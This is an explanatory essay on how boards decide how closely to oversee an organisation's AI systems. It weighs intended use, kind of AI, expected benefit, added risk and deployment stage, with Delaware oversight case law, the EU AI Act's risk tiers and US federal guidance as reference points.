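# How much oversight a board should give an AI system: intended use, kind of AI, expected benefit, new risks and stage of deployment

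## What boards do and what more oversight of an AI system means

A board of directors answers for an organisation and supervises the executives who run it. Charities and many hospitals call the members trustees. Most directors work part-time, and many boards meet about once a quarter. An organisation may use dozens of AI systems, some hidden inside software bought for another purpose. The board cannot examine them all, so it has to choose which to look at closely and which to leave to the executives. The usual principle is proportionate oversight, which means the board does more when more is at stake.

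To apply the principle that a board should do more when more is at stake, directors need to know what doing more involves and which facts about an AI system show how much is at stake. Guidance for directors points to five such facts: what the system is for, what kind of AI it is, what benefit the organisation expects, what risk the system adds, and how far its deployment has gone.

### The board, its committees and management

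A company's board delegates the daily running of the business to a chief executive and oversees how management uses that authority. A post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance applies this division to AI. Boards also have committees, small groups of directors who study one subject, such as the accounts or the organisation's risks, in more detail than the whole board can. Nearly half of Fortune 100 boards have assigned oversight of AI to a particular committee, often audit or governance, according to JD Supra's *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026).

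A large company can have several layers of oversight between its directors and a single AI model. *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* (2026), from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, describes how this works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The board holds the chief executive and the leadership team accountable for AI. Risk committees in each business unit may review particular models, a separate committee supports the approval of AI models, and an AI Risk Committee challenges and advises on the higher-risk uses. The directors oversee AI mainly as one of the material risks that the bank tracks.

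A hospital's board is responsible for the quality of care as well as for finances, but few trustees can judge a clinical tool themselves. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, issued joint guidance, which CHAI (2025) presented as a basis for hospitals' internal governance. According to the law firm Katten's summary, *New Joint Commission Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a governance group oversees how the hospital adopts and uses AI. The group has technical expertise and includes members from clinical care, IT, compliance, privacy and patient safety. The governing body receives "periodic updates", which could mean monthly or yearly, on use, outcomes and possible adverse events. The guidance is non-binding, as Fenwick's *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on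 Responsible Use of AI* notes.

Investment fund boards differ from company boards. A mutual fund pools investors' money and usually has no staff of its own; an outside firm, the investment adviser, manages it. Most of the directors are independent of that firm. The Independent Directors Council (IDC, 2026) reports that at the end of 2024 independent directors held at least three-quarters of the board seats at 89% of the fund groups in its study, with an average of seven such directors per group. The directors oversee how the adviser manages risk but do not manage it themselves, a distinction that Deloitte's *Risk management oversight and the role of the fund director* makes firmly. Thomas Kim, who runs the council, has warned against rules that would make fund boards "get involved in the day-to-day management decisions". Kim was talking about a new class of fund shares, but the concern readily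 applies to AI. Fund directors are also further removed from AI systems than company directors are, because the systems belong to the adviser or its suppliers and the directors learn about them largely by asking.

### What makes oversight heavier or lighter

An AI system's oversight level is how much a board does to oversee it. The level has five parts: who reviews the system, how often, on what evidence, whose approval the system needs, and which events trigger a report between reviews.

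The reviewer can be a single manager, a committee of managers, a committee of directors or the full board. *Implementing AI Governance*, a guide from the US National Association of Corporate Directors (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), suggests that some boards ask management for reports monthly, or even every two weeks, because quarterly meetings may not keep pace with AI.

The evidence a board sees about an AI system can range from a line in a spreadsheet to test results with an outside expert's opinion. AICD wants reports to show where the organisation uses AI, how the systems are performing and where risks are growing, without technical language that would keep directors from challenging management. Management has more control over this evidence than over any other part of oversight, because managers usually write the board papers. Sandlin and colleagues call it "circular governance"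 when the people under review set the terms of the review.

Approval means that a named person or body must consent before something goes ahead. It may be required for launching a system, changing its use, or spending above a set amount. A trigger is an event that must be reported upward without waiting for the next meeting, such as an injury to a patient or an error rate above an agreed limit. One warning sign that AICD lists for directors is that AI risks do not reach the board in good time.

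These parts can vary independently. A full board might approve a system once and never hear of it again, while a committee might study another system every quarter but have no power to stop it, and it is unclear which system gets more oversight. In the ladder below, each level includes the duties of the levels beneath it, so a higher level always means more oversight. The guides describe these arrangements separately and in general terms; the order and the details in the cells are illustrative.

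| Level | Who reviews | How often | Evidence | Who approves | What triggers a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory only | A named manager | When the entry changes | Name, purpose, owner, supplier | Whoever approves ordinary software | Nothing goes to the board |
| 2. Management review | A committee of managers | Before launch, then on a schedule | Risk assessment and test results | The managers' committee | A serious incident, to the chief executive |
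| 3. Yearly report to a board committee | Audit, risk or quality committee | Once a year | Short summary of use, performance and incidents | The managers' committee | Serious harm, to the committee's chair |
| 4. Regular committee review | The same board committee | Every quarter | Results against measures agreed in advance | The managers' committee | Any result outside the agreed limits |
| 5. Committee approval | The same board committee | Before launch and before major changes, then quarterly | Business case, test results, independent opinion | The board committee | Any breach of the conditions of approval |
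| 6. Full-board approval | All the directors | Before launch and before major changes, then at least yearly | The committee's papers and its recommendation | The full board | The same events, to the board's chair |

The lowest level of oversight is listing the AI systems in use, and every higher level depends on it because a system that nobody has listed gets no oversight. EqualAI (2026), a US non-profit that published a playbook for boards, makes a reliable inventory of AI use the first step. IoD's *AI Governance in the Boardroom*, from the UK's Institute of Directors, asks whether the organisation has a real-time inventory that includes AI inside suppliers' tools. This standard is hard to meet because suppliers add AI features to existing products, sometimes without clear disclosure, and employees use public chatbots at work without telling anyone, which AICD and others call "shadow AI".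 Any inventory will probably miss some of both.

For intermediate levels of oversight, Debevoise's *AI and Board Oversight* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, suggests as a rule of thumb that boards should consider asking for periodic briefings on any major AI project in a core business operation, including projects likely to have a large effect on revenue. It adds that management should make a specific person responsible for each project. The rule is short, but it would not cover a small system outside the core business that could hurt somebody badly.

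A higher level of oversight is not always better. The top two levels have drawbacks besides the agenda time they take. Directors who approve a system take on part of management's job, and they may find it awkward to later criticise what they voted for.

### The five factors

Each of the five factors comes down to a question that a director can ask about any system.

1. **Intended use:** what task is the system for, who will use it, and in what setting?
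2. **Kind of AI:** does the system predict something, produce content or take actions?
3. **Expected benefit:** what should the organisation, or the people it serves, gain?
4. **Added risk:** how much risk is there with the system, minus the risk of what people would do without it?
5. **Deployment stage:** where does the system stand between proposal, test, pilot, full use, change and retirement?

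*Thinking About AI* (Moynihan and Ganapathy, 2023), written for fund directors a year after the release of ChatGPT, covers most of these questions. Moynihan and Ganapathy advise directors to request periodic briefings from the adviser at board or committee meetings. The first topic they list is whether the adviser has mapped the areas where it uses AI now or could use it later. On stage of deployment, they suggest asking whether the adviser tries out applications in a "sandbox", an isolated setting where mistakes do no damage, and whether it tests them before launch and keeps testing afterwards. They explain the kinds of AI in a primer, from narrow systems for one task to generative models. Under "New and Novel Issues", they describe a risk that software adds to human work: a single coding error can repeat many times before anyone notices it, so a small slip can threaten the whole enterprise.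 They say little about benefit beyond remarking that the technology will bring both benefits and costs. They also give no rule for ranking one system above another, so a board that followed their list would learn a good deal about the adviser's AI but would still have to decide for itself where to spend its time.

The Mutual Fund Directors Forum (MFDF), a US membership body for independent fund directors, gave a shorter answer to a reader's question that December. Its *Dear Board Doc* (2023) tells directors to learn the main terms and to ask advisers how their models work, how they test them and whether they optimise them for the investor's interest. *Artificial Intelligence Oversight* (Descoteaux, 2024) links the kind of AI to its risks. Descoteaux, the forum's senior counsel, suggests that boards ask which types of AI the adviser and its suppliers use "in each instance" and what risks come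 with each use. Generative AI, she adds, could carry a much greater risk of unintended consequences. The article mentions benefit only briefly, saying that a board may request an inventory of uses and ask whether anyone has done a risk/benefit analysis.

In a later article, *Staying one step ahead*, Descoteaux starts by asking for the goals of each application, and also asks how the adviser verifies its results and whether the adviser uses AI in ways that "materially affect the services provided to the fund". That phrase is the closest these fund-board articles come to a threshold for the board's attention. The forum has not gone much further since. MFDF's list of formal guidance, which runs to October 2026, includes papers on securities lending, valuation and sub-advisers but none devoted to AI. For that month the forum scheduled a closed, unrecorded discussion of AI oversight for sitting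 directors and compliance officers, which MFDF's *In Focus* (2026) describes as a place to "work through hard questions together".

Guides for company directors are stronger on benefit and stage. Kappagoda (2025), in *Governance of AI*, would have companies choose uses of AI with a risk ranking and an estimate of the return beside each, and with an eye to how mature the technology is. Sandlin and colleagues separate pilots from systems in production and want an explicit decision to continue or stop each pilot. They would treat a conversion rate of, for example, 15 to 25% from pilot to production as realistic, which means that most of the pilots a board hears about will never reach full use. (They also think that boards should oversee AI across the whole enterprise instead of use case by use case, which would make grading single systems somebody else's work.)

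None of these guides presents all five factors as one test of how much a board should do, so the list is gathered from several of them. The Australian guide comes closest. According to AICD, the controls an organisation needs depend on the type of AI, the use case, the nature and severity of the risk, the context, and the organisation's risk appetite, meaning the amount and kind of risk that the board has agreed to accept. That list omits benefit, which the guide covers in a separate part. It also omits stage of deployment, although the guide elsewhere commends the Australian financial supervisor's demand for clear accountability from design through to decommissioning. And it concerns the controls that managers put on a system, not how much time directors spend on it.

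### Four kinds of AI and three systems in one hospital

Four terms cover most of the AI systems a board will review. Predictive AI outputs a score, a class or a forecast for a fixed task. Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through other software, as well as giving answers. A general-purpose model can be used for many tasks its maker did not list. The terms overlap because an agent usually contains a generative model, which is often general-purpose.

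An imaginary hospital makes the differences easier to see. It uses, or wants to use, three AI systems.

The first is a tool that records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a visit note, which the doctor corrects and signs. It is generative AI built on a general-purpose model. The hospital bought it from a supplier, and all its clinics already use it.

The second system warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. A predictive model calculates a risk score for each patient from heart rate, temperature, laboratory results and other entries in the medical record. When the score passes a set level, a nurse gets an alert and checks the patient. The hospital is piloting the model on two wards.

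The third is an agent that orders supplies. It tracks stocks of gloves, dressings and routine medicines, picks a supplier and places the order through the hospital's purchasing software. It is still in testing, and a human buyer confirms each order before it goes out.

If the trustees have time to look closely at only one of the three systems, they might choose the sepsis model based on intended use, because a missed warning can kill a patient. If they go by the kind of AI, they would choose the agent, the only one built to spend money and move goods by itself. If they go by deployment stage, they would choose the note tool, which is already in every clinic while the other two have barely started. Expected benefit is harder to judge, because the note tool may save each doctor a little time every day, while the sepsis model may make a very large difference to a few patients.

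Assessing added risk takes the most work, because the trustees need to know how the work is done now, including what goes wrong. Nurses already watch for sepsis and sometimes miss it, so a case that the model also misses does not by itself add risk. The model adds risk if false alarms pull nurses away from other patients, or if nurses check less often because they trust the alerts. Human buyers also make mistakes, but a buyer who mistypes a quantity usually does it once, while the agent could repeat the wrong order every night until someone noticed.

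## The view that boards should oversee the control system, not single AI systems

The hospital's trustees could ask whether management has put somebody in charge of AI, has a process for deciding which systems to use, and has controls that catch the systems that go wrong. On this view the trustees would rarely look at a single system, and would leave management to grade systems such as the note tool, the sepsis model and the purchasing agent.

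### Why a board might leave single systems to management

Directors have very little time for each system. Suppose a board meets four times a year for six hours each time, and the organisation uses sixty AI systems. If the directors discussed nothing else all year, each system would get 24 minutes. A supplier might also update a model the week after the board reviewed it, which would make the directors' opinion out of date, whereas management's process for checking updates can run all year.

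Most directors also lack the expertise to tell from test results whether a sepsis model is good enough. But they can find out whether somebody qualified tested it, whether the tester was independent of the people who wanted to buy it, and what management did about any bad results. Directors already ask such questions about the rest of the business. Gregory, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, argued in 2023 that directors should oversee AI in the same general way as other risks and legal obligations. Gregory wants boards to understand the system management has set up to govern AI, including whether the legal, risk, compliance, technology and personnel departments all have a say in it.

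Choosing AI systems also moves directors from supervising into managing. If a project fails, the executive responsible can reply that the board chose the system, and it becomes hard to hold anyone to account.

The best argument, though, is that a fault in the controls affects every system that passes through them. Suppose the hospital buys clinical models without first testing them on its own patients' records. A trustee who notices this and gets it fixed improves every later purchase, while spending the same afternoon studying the sepsis model would improve only that model.

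### The duty of oversight in Delaware

American company law supports much of this view. Many of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have spent thirty years working out what directors must do to oversee a company. Shareholders bring these cases as derivative suits, meaning they sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. The board normally decides whether to sue, so the shareholders must first show that too few directors could judge the matter impartially, usually because the directors themselves face a substantial likelihood of liability. Most rulings therefore settle only whether a case can go forward on the facts the shareholders allege.

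*In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996) set out directors' modern duty of oversight. Prosecutors had accused Caremark, a health-care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches, of paying doctors to refer patients, and the company eventually paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise the staff. Allen, the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, approved a modest settlement because the claims were so weak.

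A 1963 ruling had held that directors need not run a "corporate system of espionage" when they have no reason to suspect wrongdoing. Allen thought that this did not excuse them from arranging to be informed. Directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a system that gives them timely and accurate information about legal compliance and business performance. They can use their business judgment to decide how detailed it should be. Allen accepted that no sensible system will catch everything, and that directors of a large company cannot know about every part of it. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make them liable. He defended this demanding test by arguing that making liability easier to establish would discourage capable people from serving as directors.

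The Caremark opinion closely fits the control-system view, because it makes the board responsible for the company's information system and leaves most decisions to managers. The law requires the board itself to authorise only the most significant acts, such as a merger or the appointment of a chief executive. Buying a sepsis model would normally be far too minor to require the board's authorisation.

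Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the Caremark standard in 2006, in a case about the bank AmSouth, which had paid some $50 million in fines and penalties for failing to follow rules against money laundering. The court upheld the dismissal of the suit, as Richards, Layton & Finger's *Stone et al. v. Ritter et al* (2006) records. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable*, the court said directors breach their duty if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they have such a system but consciously fail to monitor it, and so cut themselves off from warnings. A board that never arranged to hear anything about the company's AI systems might commit the first breach, and a board that deliberately left its AI reports unread might commit the second.

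Either breach requires bad faith, which means the directors know they are neglecting their duty. Gross negligence is not enough, even though Delaware's company law treats it as close to recklessness (Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*). Delaware lets a company's charter exempt directors from damages for careless decisions, and many charters do, but the exemption cannot cover bad faith, which counts as disloyalty to the company. A board that oversees AI carelessly but in good faith will therefore usually not have to pay damages.

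### Why "mission critical" risks get stricter treatment

For more than two decades after 1996, shareholders rarely got far with these claims. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made them more credible. After a listeria outbreak in 2015, Blue Bell, one of the largest American ice cream makers, recalled all its products, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce. According to an account on JD Supra, the lower court dismissed the shareholders' suit because the board had received reports on the company's operations from managers and outsiders. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the dismissal.

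Blue Bell had food safety programmes and government inspections, but the complaint alleged that its board had no arrangement for hearing about food safety, no committee responsible for it and no regular time to discuss it. The court called food safety "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream. The test was still bad faith, but bad faith is easier to infer when the missing information concerns the one risk that could close the business, because directors who had no way of learning whether the product was safe can hardly have been trying to oversee the company.

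The Blue Bell case is a problem for the view that a board need only check that management has controls. Blue Bell's managers had some controls, but the case against its directors continued. The directors needed their own source of information about the company's central risk, so someone first had to identify that risk.

Boeing's directors have twice faced claims over this duty, both times before Zurn. After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, shareholders alleged that the board had no committee for aircraft safety and did not discuss the subject regularly. In 2021 Zurn allowed claims against the directors to proceed but dismissed those against the officers, as Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* reports. The parties then settled for $237.5 million, payable to Boeing, and the company promised to change its governance. It created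 an Aerospace Safety Committee of the board and agreed to have at least three directors with knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety.

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing 737 at 15,000 feet. Factory workers had removed four bolts to open the plug for a repair and had not put them back. Nobody had recorded the removal or inspected the work. Shareholders sued again. This time the evidence showed that the board discussed safety at every meeting and that the new committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. Zurn dismissed the suit in August 2026.

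The shareholders devoted 95 pages of their complaint to reports that the directors received, and called nearly all of them red flags. For Zurn, a red flag has to show so clearly that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm that ignoring it implies bad faith. It also has to be closely connected with the harm that follows. Even for mission-critical operations, the law "does not demand omniscience". Some of the reports covered ordinary business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce, and others covered problems that the shareholders had not linked to the missing bolts, such as debris left inside aircraft.

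After 2022, Boeing's board had most of what supporters of the control-system view recommend, and the door plug still came off. One accident doesn't prove the controls were useless, because nobody knows how many others they prevented. But the directors had evidence that one control was not improving. According to a 2023 compliance report to the audit committee, the problem of workers wrongly certifying production steps had been "steady" since 2021, despite new training and tools. Zurn regarded this as a risk that management was working on, which was enough to defeat a claim of bad faith but offered passengers little protection.

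### Reliance on officers and experts

Under section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which Gesser, Juergens and colleagues quote in *Board Oversight of AI*, directors are also "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on information, opinions or reports from the company's officers, employees and experts. The directors must reasonably believe that the subject lies within the person's professional competence, and the company, or someone acting for it, must have selected the expert with reasonable care. Gesser and colleagues describe the provision as a defence in duty-of-care cases, and conclude that directors can rely on a chief technology officer for updates on AI.

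Trustees with the same protection could rely on the chief medical officer's report about how many sepsis cases the model misses. Their argument would be weaker if they relied on the officer's opinion of the model's cybersecurity, or on the supplier's sales brochure. Section 141(e) does not protect directors who never asked for a report.

Australian law requires more of directors personally. Under section 180 of the Corporations Act, they must use the care and diligence of a reasonable person in their position, and the companies regulator can take them to court for falling short without having to prove bad faith. The Act presumes that a director's reliance on others is reasonable only if the director made an independent assessment of the advice. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the Federal Court found that directors of the property group Centro had breached their duties by approving accounts that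 listed large short-term debts as long-term ones. Management and the outside auditors had also missed the error, but the court thought the directors should have read the accounts carefully enough to notice it. If a report on an AI system contradicts what the board already knows, an Australian director would be unwise to rely on the author's expertise as a defence.

### Lawsuits about the oversight of AI

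As of mid-May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a claim that directors failed to oversee the risks of AI, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). In the nearest case, decided two years earlier, a shareholder alleged that a telecommunications company had failed to stop its parent company from centralising customer data to train AI. Law360 (2024) reports that the court dismissed the complaint because the shareholder had not shown that asking the board to sue would have been futile.

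Lawyers are already telling clients that the duty applies to AI. Bafus, Bell and Grasso write in *AI in the Boardroom* that directors must implement and monitor governance systems for AI, particularly where AI is a mission-critical risk. This prediction is sensible because the duty has never depended on which technology causes the harm, but it doesn't tell us how often a claim for breaching it would succeed.

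Directors' liability would depend largely on whether the AI system broke a law. Delaware's courts separate legal risk from business risk, and they give directors wide freedom over business risk because judges cannot easily tell in hindsight which risks were reasonable. Zurn cites a 2022 ruling that dismissed a suit over the hacking of the software company SolarWinds. The court knew of no Delaware case that had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk. A suit over a data breach at the hotel company Marriott had failed the year before. Both cases are reasonable guides to AI, since cybersecurity is also technical and hard for directors to judge.

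A model that forecasts demand badly would be a business risk, while a hiring tool can be a legal risk. Gregory describes a New York City rule that prohibits employers from using automated tools for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Directors who knew their company was ignoring the rule and did nothing would be in a much worse position than directors who had approved a useless forecasting model, even if the forecasts cost the company more.

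Courts do sometimes let oversight claims on other subjects proceed. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) covers a claim against directors and officers of a drug maker, which the court let through in September 2025. Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) describes another, over how the leaders of eXp World Holdings responded to signs of sexual misconduct. Such claims reach trial much less often. Yehonatan Shiman, on a Columbia Law School blog, suggests that an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers, which went to trial in July 2025, may have been the first against a director of a public company to get that far. The parties settled the day after the trial began, so it produced no judgment on what the directors should have done.

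For now, a company may face more legal risk for exaggerated claims about its AI than for overseeing it badly. In a fraud case, Delaware's chancellor refused to excuse false claims about a company's AI as mere sales talk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026).

### Briefing the board only on core projects

A board can choose a middle course between reviewing every AI system and reviewing none by asking for briefings only on major AI projects in core operations, a rule of thumb that Debevoise proposed in June 2025. A project counts as core if it has a large effect on revenue, or if it significantly affects the company's main risk or legal compliance controls or the experience of many customers.

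The board would also ask management to name one senior executive or committee accountable to the board for the risks of all these projects, with a different person for key projects if necessary. Debevoise explains that large AI projects often involve several senior executives, and the board cannot tell which of them is responsible for the risk. Management would also identify similar projects at competitors and explain, where it can find out, what controls those companies use. Directors without technical training could then check management's account against what competitors do, although competitors rarely publish their controls in detail.

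At the imaginary hospital, the note tool passes the test easily, since it affects nearly every clinic visit. The purchasing agent probably fails it, although a hospital that runs out of gloves has to cancel surgeries. The sepsis model is harder to place because treating patients is plainly a core operation, but a pilot on two wards may not be a "major" project. Debevoise does not define the word, and in practice the manager who draws up the list would be the first to interpret it.

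Ajay Gupta draws a similar line for hospitals in an interview for the American Hospital Association's *How Boards Should Engage in AI Decision-Making*. Gupta is vice chair of the board of Trinity Health Mid-Atlantic and runs a company that develops AI for health care. Gupta thinks trustees should begin by asking who "owns" AI in the hospital, because it may be nobody. In Gupta's view, the board should be involved in strategic questions such as whether to use AI first in clinical care or in administration, mostly by making sure that executives have a plan for deciding. The board should also be concerned with managing risk, but probably not with choosing between two vendors.

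Gupta's example shows how hard it is to keep to this view. Many organisations use software that transcribes meetings and sends notes to everyone who attended, which gives an outside tool access to hospital business. Gupta does not want the board to pick the tool, but does want it to know that management has thought through the risk and made a clear decision. That means trustees are asking about one particular kind of product. The choice of vendor can also matter a great deal to patients. If one sepsis model misses twice as many cases as another, choosing between them may affect more lives than deciding whether to start with administration or clinical care. Trustees are still badly placed to choose the model, but they could reasonably ask what evidence management used to choose it.

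### Who decides what reaches the board

Delaware's cases establish the least a board can do without its directors risking personal liability, but they are a poor guide to how much it should do. Allen left the detail of the information system to the directors, so a board might satisfy the law with one page about AI each year. After the second Boeing ruling, Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advised boards to assign responsibility for mission-critical risks, maintain procedures for escalating and fixing problems, and record at the time how they engaged with the risks reported to them. The first two measures could prevent an accident, while the records mainly help the directors afterwards. A non-profit hospital has no shareholders to bring such a suit, and enforcement usually falls to the state's attorney general.

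A board will sometimes have to examine a single system to find out whether the controls work, not only whether they exist. The trustees could ask for the note tool's original approval, its test results, the record of the supplier's last update and the complaints from doctors. If management cannot find the test results for a system used in every clinic, the trustees have reason to doubt the controls on the other systems too. This is compatible with the control-system view because the trustees are using one system as a sample, not grading it.

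The harder problem is that every control system needs a rule for which AI systems go to the board. If management writes the rule alone, it also decides which systems the directors never hear about. The board can write or approve the rule itself, which is much less work than reviewing systems one at a time. The hospital's trustees might decide in a single meeting that any system that influences treatment must go to the quality committee before it is used with patients, and that any agent able to spend more than a set amount must go to the finance committee. But to agree on even those two rules, they would have to decide that a system's purpose and its ability to act by itself are good reasons for a closer look.

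## The view that intended use should decide

A hospital could use the same language model to write an advertisement for flu vaccinations and to suggest which emergency patient a doctor should see first. A poor advertisement wastes a little money, but a poor suggestion could leave a patient who is having a heart attack in the waiting room. A board that graded only the model would have to give both uses the same grade. Supporters of use-based grading therefore want a board to look first at a system's intended use and to treat the technology as secondary.

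### Why purpose is a good place to start

Directors can judge a system's purpose without technical training. A director who cannot interpret test results can still see why mistakes in triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, are worse than mistakes in advertising. A hospital's management also knows what a system is for before buying it, when the hospital has no test results of its own. The purpose also usually stays the same when the software changes. A triage tool still sorts patients even if its supplier replaces the model inside it several times a year.

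Grading by product would hide large differences between uses. The US government's 2025 AI inventory includes 102 uses that run on some version of Microsoft's Copilot, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), and a single grade for Copilot would have to cover all of them. Grading by purpose can also group systems that share little technology. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, gave the same "high-impact" label to a tool that summarises clinical data and to a voice assistant for its call centre.

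Some researchers who study how staff should supervise AI also begin with the task. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system "for a specific task". One example is a tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The risks are missed bleeding, late diagnosis and unnecessary treatment, so a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses and a safety officer watches for a decline in the tool's performance. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) first classify the situation in which an organisation will use the AI, then assess the risk, then choose how closely people should supervise it. Both papers propose methods but do not test whether they prevent harm. They deal with supervision by staff, but a board could ask the same questions in the same order.

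### The tiers of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 turns this view into law. It sorts most AI systems by "intended purpose", the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. An organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, is a deployer and has lighter duties.

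| Tier | Examples | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; reading employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | Nobody may sell or use the system | 2 February 2025; for AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material, 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk: listed uses | Screening job applicants, credit scoring, emergency triage | Risk management, good data, records, testing, human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
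| High-risk: regulated products | Many AI medical devices | The same, alongside the product's own safety rules | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes, generated text | Tell people about the AI or mark its output | 2 August 2026; for marking by generators already on sale by then, 2 December 2026 |
| Everything else | Spam filters, stock forecasts | Support for staff to learn about AI | 2 February 2025 |

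The tiers can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk, and it must also make clear to them that they are talking to a machine.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight fields: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Within each field, it names particular uses. In employment, for example, it includes software that filters job applications but not software that writes the staff newsletter. Few of the listed uses are medical, although emergency triage is one.

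Medical AI mostly becomes high-risk under a separate provision, Article 6(1), which covers products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law and AI used as a safety component of those products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only adds convenience, efficiency or automation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

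Article 6(3) lets some systems with a listed use out of the high-risk tier. The system must pose no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence a decision, and it must fit one of four descriptions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting job applications by department.
- It improves work that a person has finished, such as the wording of a letter.
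- It spots departures from a person's usual pattern of decisions, without replacing that person's judgment.
- It does preparatory work, such as translating an application before a manager assesses it.

A system whose use is on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it uses their data to evaluate things such as their health or performance at work. The exemption also doesn't apply to medical devices and other products classified as high-risk under Article 6(1).

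The provider is the first to decide whether it qualifies for the exemption, and it saves money if it does. Before selling the system, it must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept both duties, and national authorities can demand to see the reasons. A board whose organisation buys an exempt system could reasonably ask management to get a copy of them before signing the contract.

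Article 14 requires human oversight of systems that stay in the high-risk tier. Its aim, as quoted by Kandikatla and Radeljić, is to prevent or minimise risks both in intended use and under "conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse". The measures must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The people in charge of the system must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, override it and stop it. A system's intended use determines whether Article 14 applies, but its autonomy also helps determine how much oversight it needs.

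Article 14 concerns the staff who supervise a system, and directors could easily feel reassured by it too soon. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. For example, a nurse may have the authority to ignore an alert but no time to examine the patient.

### When the EU's rules apply

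The rules for listed high-risk uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed changes in November 2025 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and the European Parliament and the Council adopted the final amendment in July 2026. Their main reasons for the delay were that the technical standards and many of the national authorities were late. The transparency duties mostly kept their original date (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*). National authorities also gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but in practice enforcement can begin only in countries that have set up their authority (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026).

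Some systems will escape the high-risk rules for much longer. A provider that lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the rules apply can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A European hospital could therefore buy a medical AI device in early 2028 and use it for years without the Act's high-risk duties ever applying. Its patients would face the same danger whether or not the duties applied, so the trustees should not base their level of oversight on when the rules take effect.

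### The American test for high-impact AI

The US government applies a similar idea to its own agencies. Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), issued as Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Memorandum M-25-21, calls for AI risk management "proportionate to the anticipated risk from its intended use". Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, access to jobs, credit and government services, health and safety, and critical infrastructure.

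The memorandum also lists fifteen categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They range from traffic control and robot movement to benefit-fraud detection. The health-care category covers patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment. An agency can rebut the presumption if an official explains in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a particular use does not meet the definition.

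An agency with a high-impact system must follow seven minimum practices. Before launch, it tests the system and completes an impact assessment. Afterwards it monitors performance, trains the operators and keeps suitable human oversight in place. It also offers affected people a human review and an appeal where appropriate, and takes feedback from users and the public. An agency that does not comply must stop using the AI, although its chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. Vought exempts small pilots on certain conditions. A board could usefully copy the impact assessment's requirements that a reviewer who did not help develop the system comment on it and that a named official sign to accept the risk.

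The test depends mostly on the words "principal basis", which are hard to apply when people and software decide together. The most detailed official reading is in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), which treats the test as "functional, not formal". Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring policy for the civil service. Suppose software summarises a job applicant's documents. If an official reads the documents and justifies the decision from them, the summary is generally not a principal basis. If officials in practice approve whatever the software produces, the summary is a principal basis, even though a person signed each decision. In the EU, the same software would probably be high-risk however carefully the official read the file, because it profiles applicants for a listed use.

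Kupor's reading is sensible, but it makes a system's grade depend on how carefully busy staff check its output. In October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said that cuts had made it untenable to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). If a use was not labeled high-impact because staff checked the output, it should get the label once they stop checking, but the agency might not notice the change.

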